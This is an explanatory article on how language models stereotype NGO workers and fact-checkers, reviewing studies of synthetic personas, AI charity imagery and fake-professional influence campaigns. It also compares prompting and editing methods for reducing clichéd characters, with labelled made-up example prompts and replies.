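Evidence that roles vary with politics comes mainly from news written by people, where the same kind of organisation can have opposite roles. Stammbach and colleagues describe an earlier study of fracking coverage in Colorado, in which a liberal newspaper often presented environmental organisations as heroes, while a conservative one cast people from the oil and gas industry as heroes. In the climate articles that Otmakhova and Frermann studied, right-leaning outlets made scientists heroes more often than other outlets did, often by quoting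 "experts" who rejected mainstream climate science. A model trained on all these outlets could plausibly change a character's role to suit the politics of the prompt.

A model could also refuse to write the story. *Bias of AI-generated content* describes a test in which models were asked to write news as a journalist who believed in male superiority. ChatGPT refused about 89% of the time, while none of the other models refused. Leaving refusals out of the count would make a model seem more willing to write villains than it is.

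A researcher could test this hypothesis fairly easily by requesting stories about the same event for a newspaper with no stated politics, one that supports NGOs and fact-checkers, and one that distrusts them.

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The neutral stories resemble the supportive ones, and only the hostile ones contain many villains | The hypothesis is right |
| The neutral stories fall halfway between the other two | The model does not idealise the job by default |
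| Even the hostile stories contain few villains | The model resists the invitation, or writes villains too mild to recognise |
| Accountants are heroes equally often in the neutral stories | The model idealises main characters in general |

The researcher should also vary the event in the story. A model may cast a fact-checker as a censor in a story about deleted posts, even when the prompt doesn't mention politics, but it probably won't in a story about a fake cancer cure.

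## Where these portrayals are used and what harm they can do

The harm a stereotyped character can do depends mostly on who relies on it. A saintly aid worker is unlikely to matter in a bedtime story but would be a serious problem in a survey of aid workers' opinions.

### Stand-ins for survey participants and users

Some researchers and companies now ask a model to answer questions as a certain kind of person instead of recruiting real participants, because this is faster and cheaper. Suppose an aid agency wants to know why its field staff don't use a new reporting app, and asks a model to reply as 100 NGO workers. If the model makes nearly all of them devoted to the cause and grateful for the app, the agency won't learn that some nurses can't get a signal or that some drivers doubt anyone reads the reports.

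Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson tested such substitutes in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. They told GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open models to answer from the perspective of an American with a particular race, gender, age or disability, and collected 100 answers per group and question from each model. They also collected answers from members of each group and from outsiders imitating them. They used the term *misportrayal* for cases where a model's answers were more like the outsiders' imitations than the members' answers.

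Four models and six measures of similarity gave 24 comparisons for each group. When asked what it is like to belong to the group, the models gave answers significantly closer to the imitations in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. When GPT-4 spoke about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see the faces of people at the border. The effect did not appear when the models judged whether a message was offensive, because naming a group hardly changed those answers.

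The researchers' explanation is that people rarely state their own identity when they write, so a text that names a group may well come from an outsider. Something similar could happen with jobs, which the study did not cover. Fact-checkers write about claims and seldom mention their job, while politicians who resent fact-checkers talk about them freely. A model's training data may therefore contain more about how others see fact-checkers than about how fact-checkers think.

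The models' answers also varied less than people's on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 onto a five-point scale, the answers tended to cover only three points. Raising the temperature did not solve this, because GPT-4's text became incoherent before its answers were as varied in meaning as people's. Replacing the label "Black man" or "Black woman" with a name common in that group usually brought the answers closer to those of real group members, but names helped less for White people.

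All four models date from 2023. The researchers expect the same problems in newer models trained on online text in the same way, and a later study gives this some support. In *A Tale of Two Identities*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 126 people in the United States six questions about themselves, such as "Please describe your average day." In May 2025, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 answered the same questions while playing personas that matched the participants. The four versions of the prompt ranged from the persona's race alone to a full profile with age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status, and produced 1,512 personas in total.

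The table shows how much the texts within each group differed in meaning when the prompt specified only race. Higher numbers mean more variety.

| Group | Generated personas | Real people |
|---|---|---|
| White | 1.68 | 1.92 |
| Black | 1.39 | 1.88 |
| Hispanic | 1.19 | 1.97 |
| Asian | 1.11 | 1.86 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 1.10 | 1.91 |

Real people varied about equally in every group, but the models varied much less when they wrote as anyone who wasn't White. Across all groups, giving characters a full profile, including a job and a relationship, raised the models' score from 1.62 to 1.71, which closed only about a third of the gap to the human score of 1.91.

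The words that most distinguished the models' Hispanic personas from their White ones included "abuela" (grandmother) and "salsa". For the real Hispanic participants, they included "technical", "science" and "design". The comparison is somewhat unfair because the prompts stated the persona's race, while the questionnaire for people did not mention race. A real person who was told "You are a Hispanic man" before describing himself might also mention his grandmother. But this difference can't easily explain why the texts remained so similar with a full profile.

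Product designers also use personas, which are invented customers who help a team picture its users. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues cite one study in which people rated model-written personas about as highly as those written by human experts. In another, raters found the personas informative, believable and relatable, even though the personas' ages, occupations and problems were biased. A design team therefore can't rely on its sense of whether a persona is realistic. A team that already expects fact-checkers to be humourless will probably find a humourless persona especially convincing.

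Both studies of synthetic people show that the models' answers misrepresent the groups. Neither study examined decisions based on those answers, so a bad app or a bad policy is a plausible consequence that they did not demonstrate.

### Training exercises and fiction

Trainers can also have a model play the other people in a role-play exercise. A new aid worker might practise persuading a village water committee to move a pump. Bian and colleagues found fewer words of disagreement in simulated conversations than in human ones, so the committee may give in too easily. It might thank the trainee for suggesting a new site without telling her that the site floods every spring. A trainee fact-checker who practises on a helpful press officer would be equally unprepared for one who hangs up.

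This harm is plausible because practice is supposed to resemble the job. To demonstrate it, researchers would need to compare how trainees handle real meetings after rehearsing with a model and after rehearsing with people.

Readers don't expect a fictional character to be statistically typical, and a novelist may want a saint or a pedant. The most obvious harm of a stereotype in fiction is to the story, because readers have met the character many times before. Stereotypes are less clearly acceptable in teaching materials, since pupils may take an invented interview with a fact-checker as information about the job.

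### Charity campaigns

The closest evidence from the aid sector is about images. In *Artificial Authenticity* (2026), David Girling and Deborah Adesina of the University of East Anglia analysed 171 AI-generated images from campaigns by 17 organisations, including Amnesty International, Plan International and the World Health Organization. Nearly 70% of the images imitated photographs. Poverty was the most common theme, with 51 images, many of them showing children.

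Girling and Adesina also analysed more than 400 public comments on the campaigns. Of these, 141 discussed the ethics or authenticity of AI images and 122 criticised their technical or visual quality. Only 80 engaged with the humanitarian issue. Labels did not prevent this focus on the images, although 85% of the images had one.

The study is good evidence that AI images can distract from a campaign, but it can't show how much a charity loses by using them, because the comments reveal what people discussed, not whether they gave less money. The university's summary also has no comparable figures for ordinary photographs, and commenters may often ignore the cause under those too.

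Arsenii Alenichev, a researcher at the Institute of Tropical Medicine in Antwerp, has compiled another collection, with more than 100 AI-generated images from charity campaigns, according to Futurism's *Charities Using AI-Generated Photos of Starving Children to Raise Money*. Alenichev, de Laat and colleagues (2025) call the trend "poverty porn 2.0" in *The ethics of global health communication in the artificial intelligence era*. Fairpicture's *Poverty Porn in the era of generative AI* (2023) defines poverty porn as content, explicitly including text, that sensationalises or objectifies people in poverty or crisis, or invites pity for them.

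Neither collection can show how common the practice is, because the researchers looked for AI images and did not sample charities at random. Charity Digital reports a figure of 16.4% of charities, citing The Saltways, which makes films for charities and so has an interest in the result. According to Bracegirdle's *AI-generated imagery in the charity sector…we need to talk*, the company surveyed 116 professionals, so the figure probably represents 19 people.

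Most of this criticism is about how the images portray people who need help, but aid workers appear in some of them. In *The elephant in the room*, Alenichev, Kingori and colleagues (2024) gave the image generator Midjourney the prompt "doctors help children in Africa". It produced a white saviour scene and, in another picture, an elephant as the doctor. *Why AI-generated ‘poverty porn’ fake images need to be stopped* (Benest, 2025) describes stock pictures of white volunteers hugging African children and foreign doctors bringing them modern medicine. These are selected examples, but they show how a flattering portrayal of an aid worker can be unfair to the people being helped, who are usually shown only as suffering and grateful.

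Some of these findings probably apply to written appeals, and others depend on the picture.

| Finding about images | Does it apply to text? |
|---|---|
| Many images show poverty and rescue | Probably, since a story can also make residents wait for an NGO worker to save them |
| Viewers criticise visual flaws | Not directly, because fluent text gives readers fewer obvious signs of AI |
| Labels don't stop people from discussing AI | Possibly, if a charity labels its text |
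| A picture of a doctor shows skin colour | Only sometimes, because a story can leave ethnicity out |
| Nobody in the picture exists | Yes, if the charity presents an invented worker's story as real testimony |

The last row is the most serious. Civil Society's *Rise in AI ‘poverty porn’ hurting charity sector, research warns* (2026) describes the East Anglia report's warning that donors could give money because of fabricated evidence they believe is real. Elara's account of the little girl at the clinic would be equally false evidence in a fundraising letter, and correcting the stereotype would improve the letter without making it honest.

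Charities can also have good reasons to use invented people. Bond's *Artificial authenticity* (2026) points out that a generated image can spare survivors of conflict or abuse the distress of being photographed. A composite character can protect people in a written appeal in the same way, provided the charity tells readers she is a composite. But in the East Anglia study, donors often rejected generated images even when the aim was to protect someone.

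Critics disagree about how much to blame AI. Sadki, writing from within the aid sector, blames the sector's colonial mindset and says that organisations should not use software as an excuse. *Assembling a global health image*, a study based on photographers' experiences, supports part of this argument by describing how they increasingly stage and re-enact stereotyped scenes for real photographs. Appeals written by people may be no more neutral than those written by models. A charity that wants to know whether a model has made its letters more stereotyped should compare them with its old letters, without assuming that the old ones were accurate.

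### False professionals

People who run covert influence campaigns invent professionals to deceive. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two campaigns that had used ChatGPT. One was a Russian operation with a front research centre in Latin America, whose supposed leader, "Mia Clark", did not exist. The operators hired local researchers, who apparently did not know whom they were working for. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), these researchers produced much of the centre's published research themselves.

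The same operators used ChatGPT to help fake leaked documents and audio recordings. In one recording, a supposed employee of Bolivia's state water company said the government was about to cut off the water in La Paz. The government had to issue a denial (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*).

The other campaign was Iranian and used seven invented journalists. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under their names. One outlet had almost two million Facebook followers, but the articles often drew few comments. OpenAI rates the impact of such campaigns from 1 to 6, and few get more than a 2. It gave the Russian campaign a 5 and the Iranian one a 4.

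A campaign can also falsely claim links to real people and organisations. Brandt's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* describes a supposed research institute at the centre of another operation that OpenAI attributed to Russia. The institute's website listed experts who had never heard of it and named UNICEF as a partner, which UNICEF denied. The operation had a modest reach, and the institute disputed press reports about it.

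Fake fact-checkers exist too, with or without AI. Russia's foreign ministry presented a "Global Fact-Checking Network" in April 2025, and experts told DW's *Fact check* (2025) that it spreads propaganda. Euronews (2025) notes that its name closely resembles that of the established International Fact-Checking Network. Cardiff University's *Facing the Truth* describes how Russian state-linked operations copy the language, format and methods of real fact-checkers to make their own claims more credible.

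Organizations other than governments also invent professionals. Tom's Hardware reports on a news site that published 94 articles and used bots with made-up reporters' names to ask real people for interviews.

In these campaigns, false claims spread, editors published work by people who did not exist, and local researchers unknowingly worked for a foreign operation. This harm came from the deception, and nothing in these accounts shows that stereotyped writing made it worse. The standard fact-checker that models write, who is calm and precise and has a source for everything, might make a fake site easier to write. But Mia Clark could have been more convincing with a less predictable personality. Removing stereotypes therefore does not protect against this kind of misuse, and could even help the people responsible.

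Some of the harm may fall on real NGOs and fact-checkers. Where people already suspect NGOs of serving a foreign power, a front organisation that really does serve one makes the suspicion easier to believe. Fact-checkers also have more fakes to examine. AI-generated falsehoods now make up nearly a quarter of what one British organisation checks, according to Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026), although some of those claims would probably have circulated without AI.

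### Does a low-stakes draft hurt anyone?

Most generated text is nothing like a survey or a propaganda campaign, and a stereotype in a single casual draft seems unlikely to do much harm. Someone who asks for a comic sketch about a fact-checker for an office party, for example, will get a humourless woman with glasses. The traits are often flattering, the user can change them, and neither profession is an obvious target of discrimination. None of the studies described here found that a single draft like this harmed anyone. A rule that every fictional aid worker must be free of clichés would waste people's time.

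The objection is weaker when applied to all drafts together. Each user sees only one story and has no reason to worry about it, but the model may be writing almost the same character for thousands of others. If many of those stories reach readers, they could affect what people expect of these jobs. A student with a loud laugh might decide fact-checking is not for her, or a donor might wonder why a real aid worker wants a salary.

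Whether stories have this effect needs to be tested. Kay and colleagues found that image search results affected people's beliefs about a workforce, which makes it more plausible that text does too. But readers know that a story is invented, whereas image search results look like information about the world. The experiments also measured beliefs about gender, and the belief that aid workers are selfless may respond differently.

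Text written for a low-stakes purpose can also end up in a more serious use. A charity's communications officer might ask a model for a sample profile of a field worker to test a page layout. If a colleague later publishes the page without checking it, the charity has made a false statement about its staff. Labelling the profile as fictional when it is first written would prevent this more reliably than making the character less stereotyped.

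How much effort to spend on a portrayal depends on its use. A generated NGO worker needs careful checking if anyone will treat her answers as evidence, if a charity will publish her story under its name, or if the same prompt will produce hundreds of similar characters. A stereotypical detail, such as a fact-checker's glasses, matters little in something written for an office party.

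## Prompts that reduce stereotyped portrayals

The cheapest remedy is to end the prompt with a sentence such as "Avoid stereotypes." It is also one of the least reliable.

### Telling the model to be fair

In *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, Wan and Chang (2024) had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B write biographies, professor reviews and reference letters. Each prompt stated the person's gender and race, as in "Emily, a female White professor". A classifier then labelled every sentence as *agentic* (the person leads, asserts or starts something) or *communal* (the person helps, cares or keeps up relationships). For each group, the researchers subtracted the percentage of communal sentences from the percentage of agentic ones. Their bias score is the variance of this figure between groups, averaged over gender, race and the two combined. A score of 0 means the model described every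 group as equally agentic.

The researchers ran 96 prompts for each type of text, with and without a fairness instruction at the end. The table shows the bias score without and with the instruction.

| Model | Biographies | Professor reviews | Reference letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 65.8 → 29.9 | 43.3 → 37.6 | 32.7 → 39.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.2 → 85.9 | 60.2 → 9.5 | 44.4 → 33.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.4 → 33.7 | 32.0 → 74.5 | 33.7 → 86.4 |

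The instruction reduced the score in five cases and raised it in four. The changes look larger than they are because variance squares the differences. For Mistral's reference letters, where the score rose, the typical spread between groups grew from about 6 percentage points to about 9.

Some of the changes are probably due to chance. Without any instruction, Mistral's gender score for professor reviews was 36.6 on the full set of 600 prompts but only 0.05 on the sample of 96. The results are therefore better evidence that the instruction doesn't reliably help than that it does harm.

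Wan and Chang suggest that the models haven't learned how to make a text fairer. The instruction gives them little help, since it names a fault without specifying what to write instead. Mentioning the fault may even prompt the models to produce it. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* suggests this explanation for a similar failure in newer models. The study tested 20 models, including GPT-5.4 Nano and DeepSeek V4 Flash, with an instruction to avoid clichéd names. The collision rate rose in 13 of them, and the average across all 20 rose by 1.1 percentage points, which could be chance.

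An instruction can also push every job in the same direction. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026) added debiasing prompts to requests for videos of people at work. Bias fell for jobs that Sora had associated with men or White people. But Sora's existing association of nurses and elementary school teachers with women grew stronger, as did its association of postal workers with Black people. If a model already portrays most aid workers as women, a debiasing prompt might increase the proportion.

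*Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) compares several debiasing prompts on sentences that mention two jobs and a pronoun. In a made-up example, "The fact-checker phoned the driver because she was late," the model has to choose who "she" is. The bias score measures how much the model's choice of job depends on the pronoun's gender, averaged over 40 jobs, and 0 is ideal. For Llama 3 8B, a plain instruction lowered the score only from 27.8 to 25.8.

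Putting examples in the prompt helped more. With 100 solved sentences that went against gender stereotypes, mostly about the jobs with the strongest bias, the score fell to 15.1, though few people will write that many examples for a newsletter story. Even with these examples, the pattern of bias across jobs was almost unchanged (a correlation of 0.91 with the model's original biases).

### Describing the work instead of naming the job

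A more promising approach is to give the model a specific situation to write about. As described earlier, GPT-4's personas became less caricatured as the topic became more specific. A prompt with only a job title leaves the model to invent the day's events, the setting and the other characters. A better prompt includes a task, a place, an employer, a constraint and somebody who disagrees.

Adding biographical facts to a prompt is different from giving a character something to do. *More Is Not More* (2026) describes 20 invented people at four levels of detail. By the third level, a schoolteacher called Sarah Johnson has a household income of about $78,000, two young children, a Baptist faith and moderate Democratic views. None of these facts gives her anything to do, and each is another label for the model to build on. In the study by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, even full profiles left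 most of the gap in variety between models and people.

The user should also choose the persona's details. *DeepPersona* (2025) warns that a model left to fill in a persona's attributes chooses common, mainstream ones, so the profiles end up similar. Asking for "an NGO worker with a detailed and realistic background" may therefore produce only a longer description of the same stereotypical character.

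The wording of the role matters too. Lutz and colleagues compared nine kinds of prompt, combining three ways of assigning a role with three ways of indicating race and gender. All five models consistently used fewer marked words when the prompt used the interview format described in the first section, and when it gave a title and surname, such as "Ms. Garcia", instead of a label such as "a Hispanic woman".

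Both choices also narrowed the differences between groups. For self-descriptions by Llama 3.3 70B, the study's regression implies the following standard deviations in the number of marked words per group.

| Prompt | Spread between groups |
|---|---|
| "You are" with a label | 14.3 |
| "Think of" with a label | 13.9 |
| Interview with a label | 9.0 |
| "You are" with a title and surname | 8.4 |

Prompting with names and interviews generally made the self-descriptions more varied in meaning, though less clearly for Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. It also nearly eliminated replies in other languages, which the models had mostly given when playing Hispanic characters.

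The study did not test occupations, and a surname doesn't indicate a person's job. The closest equivalent for a job is to describe the work, which is easy to try. "Ruth tests wells for a charity" gives a story the information it needs without the label "NGO worker". It is also easy to try an interview format, in which someone asks Ruth what she did on Tuesday and she begins to answer.

Another approach is to hide the label at first. Sivakumar and colleagues tested an existing method that replaces loaded terms with neutral placeholders, then repeats the prompt with the original words. It cut Llama 3 8B's score to 5.7, the lowest of any method they tried on that model, but weakened the link to the original biases much less in Mistral 7B and Falcon 40B. In a version for stories that seems to be untested, a user could first ask for the events of a "person's" day, then reveal the job and ask for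 only the changes it requires.

### Asking for several candidates

A specific prompt improves one story, but a model may still write nearly the same story each time. Zhang and colleagues propose *verbalized sampling*, in which the user asks the model for several answers at once and a probability for each. They developed it to counter typicality bias, the preference for familiar text described earlier.

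The idea is that a different question has a different most likely answer. The most likely reply to "Write a story about a fact-checker" is the most typical story. The most likely reply to a request for five stories with probabilities is a list that roughly reflects the range the model learned in pretraining. A user can apply the method to characters as follows:

1. Ask for five possible characters in a sentence or two each, with the probability of each.
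2. Tell the model to sample from the full range of possibilities, or only from those with a probability below 0.10 if the results are still too typical.
3. Draw one candidate with dice or a random number generator.
4. Ask for the full story about that character in a new conversation.

In their writing tests, Zhang and colleagues asked for five complete texts and kept them all. Short sketches take less work to generate, but the model may still revert to its usual patterns when it writes the story. The random draw should take place outside the model because Jang and colleagues found that models can state probabilities and then fail to follow them.

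Suppose a model lists these five fact-checkers (the figures are invented). The stated probabilities add up to 0.80, so we divide each by 0.80 before drawing.

| Candidate | Stated probability | Chance in the draw |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved former auditor | 0.32 | 40% |
| Talkative former radio reporter | 0.20 | 25% |
| Nervous trainee | 0.12 | 15% |
| Retired chemistry teacher, part-time | 0.10 | 12.5% |
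| Night editor who also runs the sports page | 0.06 | 7.5% |

If the list of candidates stayed the same, two stories would share a character 27% of the time with the model's weighted chances and 20% of the time with equal chances. Equal chances suit a publisher who wants variety, but a simulation would need weighted chances based on accurate probabilities, and there are no figures on fact-checkers to check the model's probabilities against.

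Zhang and colleagues tested the method on models such as GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. In creative writing, it produced texts 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied in meaning as those from direct requests. Readers also rated pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Text | One at a time | List of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
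| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

One story prompt was the opening "Without a goodbye". Three stories from direct prompting all began with a woman called Elara vanishing from her side of the bed. The stories from verbalized sampling were about an email from a friend moving to Patagonia, the last star in the universe going out, and a DJ who collapses behind his turntables.

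Verbalized sampling recovers only part of the lost variety. In a test with poems, a Llama base model scored 45.4% for variety. After preference training, its successor Tulu 3 scored 10.8% with direct requests and about 30% with verbalized sampling. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones. The extra demands also hurt the smaller models' writing more. Asking for too many candidates in one prompt lowers quality too.

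In another test, models played potential donors while someone tried to persuade them to give to Save the Children, and the researchers compared the results with real conversations. With verbalized sampling, the amounts donated were closer to those of real participants, and the simulated donors resisted and changed their minds more as people do. Their language was still more complicated than that of real people. A charity rehearsing an appeal would learn more from these simulated donors than from a model that agrees to donate at the first request.

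Independent results for verbalized sampling are mixed. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested it on simple questions with many correct answers. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the correct ones when asked for a plain list and 77.6% with the original verbalized sampling prompt. For Llama 8B, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. Listing facts differs from inventing characters, but a plain request for five different fact-checkers is worth trying first.

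The method works well for names. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, models wrote stories with placeholders for names, then proposed five sets of names with probabilities, and a program drew one set. This cut the collision rate by 89% on average.

Style is harder to vary than facts. *Synonymix* (2026) used gpt-oss-120b to write invented life stories and found that they repeated the same phrasing even when their facts differed. A "fluorescent lamp" and a "kitchen floor" appeared in several. Verbalized sampling did not remove this repetition. Stories about five NGO workers with different pasts could therefore still share stock phrases, such as "heart in her throat".

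### Asking the model to check itself

Self-review prompts direct the model to find and correct its own stereotypes. *Self-Debiasing Large Language Models* (2024) proposes two versions for multiple-choice questions. In one, the model explains which answers rely on invalid assumptions before it chooses. In the other, it answers first and is then instructed to remove bias and answer again.

When Sivakumar and colleagues tried both prompts on Llama 3 8B, the bias score rose from 27.8 to 29.0 with one and 29.6 with the other. Two other self-review prompts gave 28.5 and 28.6. This is weak evidence of harm, because adding irrelevant sentences such as "all people are alive" raised the score by a similar amount, to an average of 28.9.

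One reason may be that the review comes too late. *Self-Debias* (2026) argues that when a reasoning model takes a stereotyped step early, its later steps tend to justify that step instead of correcting it. If the same happens in fiction, a user should check the outline before the model writes the story. Giving the residents a decision to make is easier then than after the model has written four paragraphs of them waiting at a pump.

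The request can also be too vague. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) instead gives the model definitions of two specific faults, repeating a stereotype and bringing in irrelevant information, then has it re-examine its reasoning. A similar prompt for an NGO story might read:

> List every detail about the main character that neither the task nor my prompt required. Then say who notices the problem, who decides what to do and who only waits for help. Do not rewrite anything yet.

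This made-up prompt asks for evidence that the user can check before deciding which details to remove. A question such as "Is this story stereotyped?" invites a yes or no that may be wrong.

Another option is to have a separate program choose which sentences the model rewrites. Wan and Chang used their classifier to pick out communal sentences, then asked the model to make only those more agentic. This lowered the bias score in six of the nine cases, one more than the plain instruction, and gave the lowest score in five. But it raised the score for Mistral's professor reviews from 32.0 to 63.8, because the groups benefited unequally. The share of agentic sentences rose by 27 points for Black men but only 13 for Black women.

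A better score also doesn't guarantee a better text. In one example, GPT-3.5 wrote that Carmen, "as a Hispanic female professor", brought a unique perspective to her accounting class. Selective rewriting kept the remark about her ethnicity and changed the perspective to "unique and strategic". The plain fairness instruction removed the remark but produced a lower agentic score (50% against 56%). A classifier trained to detect portrayals of fact-checkers as cold could likewise miss that they are all shown working alone.

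Self-review may still improve a particular text. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as effective against social bias and toxic language even though it hardly changes the model's internal representations. The next conversation therefore starts with the same associations, and each new text needs its own review.

### What each method costs

The methods address different problems, so a user can combine them. None of the studies tested them on portrayals of NGO workers or fact-checkers.

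| Method | What it is meant to change | Main tests | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | Bias in general | Descriptions of people, pronouns, names, videos | One sentence |
| Concrete situation | What the text is about | Forum comments and interviews by demographic personas | A few minutes of thought |
| Interview or surname | The influence of a label | Self-descriptions by demographic personas | Almost none |
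| Verbalized sampling | Variety between texts | Stories, poems, jokes, conversations, names | Up to five times the text if only one of five is used |
| Self-review | Faults in one text | Mostly multiple-choice questions | At least one more reply, and time to check it |

For a single story, a concrete situation is the best place to start. Verbalized sampling becomes worthwhile when someone needs many characters.

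### Two prompts, before and after

The first section used the prompt "You are an NGO worker. In about 60 words, describe your day after a rumour spread that the town's water is unsafe." Here is a made-up improvement:

> Write a diary entry of about 100 words by Daniel Otieno, who tests water for a small charity in Kisumu, the Kenyan city where he grew up. People say the water at one kiosk is unsafe. His test takes 24 hours. The kiosk's owner wants to open today and reminds him, correctly, that the charity closed her kiosk by mistake in March. End the entry before the result arrives.

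The same request for a fact-checker could become:

> Write a diary entry of about 100 words by Joana Reis, who checks claims for a regional newspaper in Porto. A post says that water in the old town has made forty people ill. The utility's tests are clean, but it took the samples at the treatment plant. Her editor needs a verdict by six. She wants to call the claim unproven. Her colleague Rui reasonably objects that readers will take that to mean the water is safe.

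| Added detail | Daniel | Joana | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Daniel Otieno | Joana Reis | The model can't choose Elara or Sarah Chen |
| Task | Tests one kiosk's water | Checks one claim | The text has a subject other than the character's virtues |
| Place | The city where he grew up | Porto | Daniel is not a foreign rescuer, and the model can't default to a nameless village or an American newsroom |
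| Employer | A small charity that makes mistakes | A regional newspaper | Both have colleagues, limits and a reputation to look after |
| Constraint | A 24-hour test | Samples from the wrong place, and a deadline | Neither can settle the matter at once |
| Disagreement | The owner is right about March | Rui has a point | Somebody else shows good judgement |
| Ending | Before the result | Left open | Daniel can't save the town in the last line |

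Neither prompt mentions temperament, because a line like "Daniel is not a saint" or "Joana is funny" would make that trait the subject of the story. A disagreement gives both characters a reason to be patient, irritable or amusing.

These made-up replies show the sort of text to hope for. Daniel's diary:

> I took the sample at ten, and it has to stay in the incubator until ten tomorrow. Mrs Akinyi wants to open now. She sells two hundred jerrycans a day and school fees are due on Friday. I told her to wait. "Like in March?" she said. In March we closed her for three days because somebody in our office had mixed up two bottles. I had no answer to that. In the end she opened. I wrote BOIL FIRST on a piece of cardboard for the counter, and she made me write it again, larger.

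Joana's diary:

> I had typed "false" by eleven, because the utility's tests were clean. Then I saw that the samples came from the plant, six kilometres from the old town, and nobody could tell me when anyone last tested a tap there. I rang the woman who wrote the post. She had counted forty people by asking her neighbours, and laughed when we found two of them on her list twice. I changed the rating to "unproven". Rui says readers will think it means "safe". I said that isn't what the word means, and he said they will read it that way anyway. It's ten to six and we are still working on the headline.

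Daniel is as kind as Elara and Joana is as careful as Sarah Chen, but in Daniel's and Joana's stories the other people know things and make decisions.

A real model may do worse, for example by having Mrs Akinyi thank Daniel with tears in her eyes. The user can then add to the prompt that she is still annoyed when he leaves. Every reply to Daniel's prompt would also include a kiosk, so anyone who needs a batch should write several prompts with different situations.

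### Reversed and smuggled stereotypes

Asking for the opposite of a saintly aid worker can produce another stereotype. A user who writes "Make the aid worker flawed and realistic" may get a man who drinks too much, mocks the donors and no longer believes in anything. He is as familiar as the saint, and aid workers have long called such characters mercenaries and misfits. A fact-checker who publishes on a hunch and laughs about it later is an even worse portrayal, because she is no longer doing the job.

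Sivakumar and colleagues show that a prompt can overcorrect a bias. They began prompts with reversed stereotypes, such as the statement that all flutists are men and all drummers are women. Llama 3 8B's bias score fell from 27.8 to 18.1, but the correlation with its original biases went from 0.98 to −0.62, so the model now tended to link jobs with the opposite gender from before. Replacing "all" with "most" worked better, lowering the score to 9.3, though the correlation was still negative. In Falcon 40B, the "all" version hardly changed the pattern. Overcorrecting prompts about aid workers could similarly replace a batch of saints with a batch of cynics, which would be no more varied.

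Details in a prompt can also introduce a new stereotype unnoticed. "She gave up a career in banking" makes the story about the aid worker's sacrifice. "A remote village" suggests that the residents have no clinic, committee or opinions of their own. If a fact-checker "lives alone with her cat", the model will probably portray her as cold.

Even neutral-looking details in a prompt can introduce stereotypes. *The Personality Trap* (2026) raises the concern that a model may draw on stereotypes when it infers someone's demographic background from personality scores. Calling a fact-checker "highly conscientious and introverted" could therefore affect the age or gender the model assigns, as well as the character's manner. Names also carry unintended associations. When Lutz and colleagues gave models surnames common among Black Americans, a model described one "Mr. Jeanbaptiste" as a history enthusiast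 from Paris.

The user can check a prompt for stereotypes by changing one detail and keeping everything else the same. For example, they can move Daniel from Kisumu to Oslo and see whether the kiosk owner argues better. Changing Joana's job from the newspaper to accounting, where she checks the utility's bills, can show whether the model still makes her colder when she works for a newspaper. If Mrs Akinyi is grateful in the Kisumu version but sarcastic in the Oslo one, the prompt needs more detail about her.

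## Editing a text and controlling repetition across many texts

Even with a careful prompt, a model can write a fact-checker who adjusts her glasses. An editor working on a single story can decide whether to keep that detail by reading the story. In a batch of 200 stories, the editor also has to count how often the detail appears, because it may look harmless in each story but recur in 150 of them.

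### Four steps for a single text

1. Underline every trait, gesture and motive that the text attaches to the person with the job. A list of marked words from other texts about the role can suggest what to look for.
2. Look for support for each one in the facts, which may come from the prompt, an interview or the rest of the story.
3. Swap the job title for another one and see whether the sentence still reads naturally.
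4. Delete the phrase, replace it with a concrete act, or keep it.

The swap works because most editors share the stereotype. "The accountant fought for the girl, because hope is stubborn" sounds like a joke, so the original sentence must rely on the reader's idea of an NGO worker. But "The accountant drove to the clinic with test kits" also sounds odd, only because accountants don't test water, so the editor needs the answers to both steps 2 and 3.

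| | Natural with another job | Odd with another job |
|---|---|---|
| Facts support it | Keep | Keep, as probable job content |
| Facts don't support it | Ordinary invention: keep or cut as a matter of style, but count it in a batch | Probable role stereotype: delete or replace |

The choice of the other job matters. An accountant who hates small talk sounds about as natural as a fact-checker who does, because people imagine both as dry. It helps to make a second comparison with a job such as nurse or plumber.

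*Acmite* (2026), a method for reducing gender bias in language models, includes similar rules for a model that edits text. In one example, the original text focuses on a nurse's maternal warmth and plays down her clinical authority, and the rewrite shows a professional responding to an emergency. In another, the model keeps a female engineer unchanged because the task asked for one and the text describes how she leads by evidence. A separate instruction for rewriting stereotypes forbids replacing them with their reverse.

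### The sample passages, line by line

The prompts for the two passages in the first section included only the detail that a rumour had spread about unsafe water, so an editor has few facts to work with. In this table, the swapped job is accountant.

| Elara's passage | Do the facts support it? | With the job swapped | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm Elara" | No | Natural | Delete. A short diary entry needs no name, and models overuse this one |
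| "I have given twelve years to people the world forgot" | No | Odd | Delete. It turns a job into a sacrifice |
| "I drove to the clinic with test kits" | Yes, it follows from the rumour | Odd | Keep, as job content |
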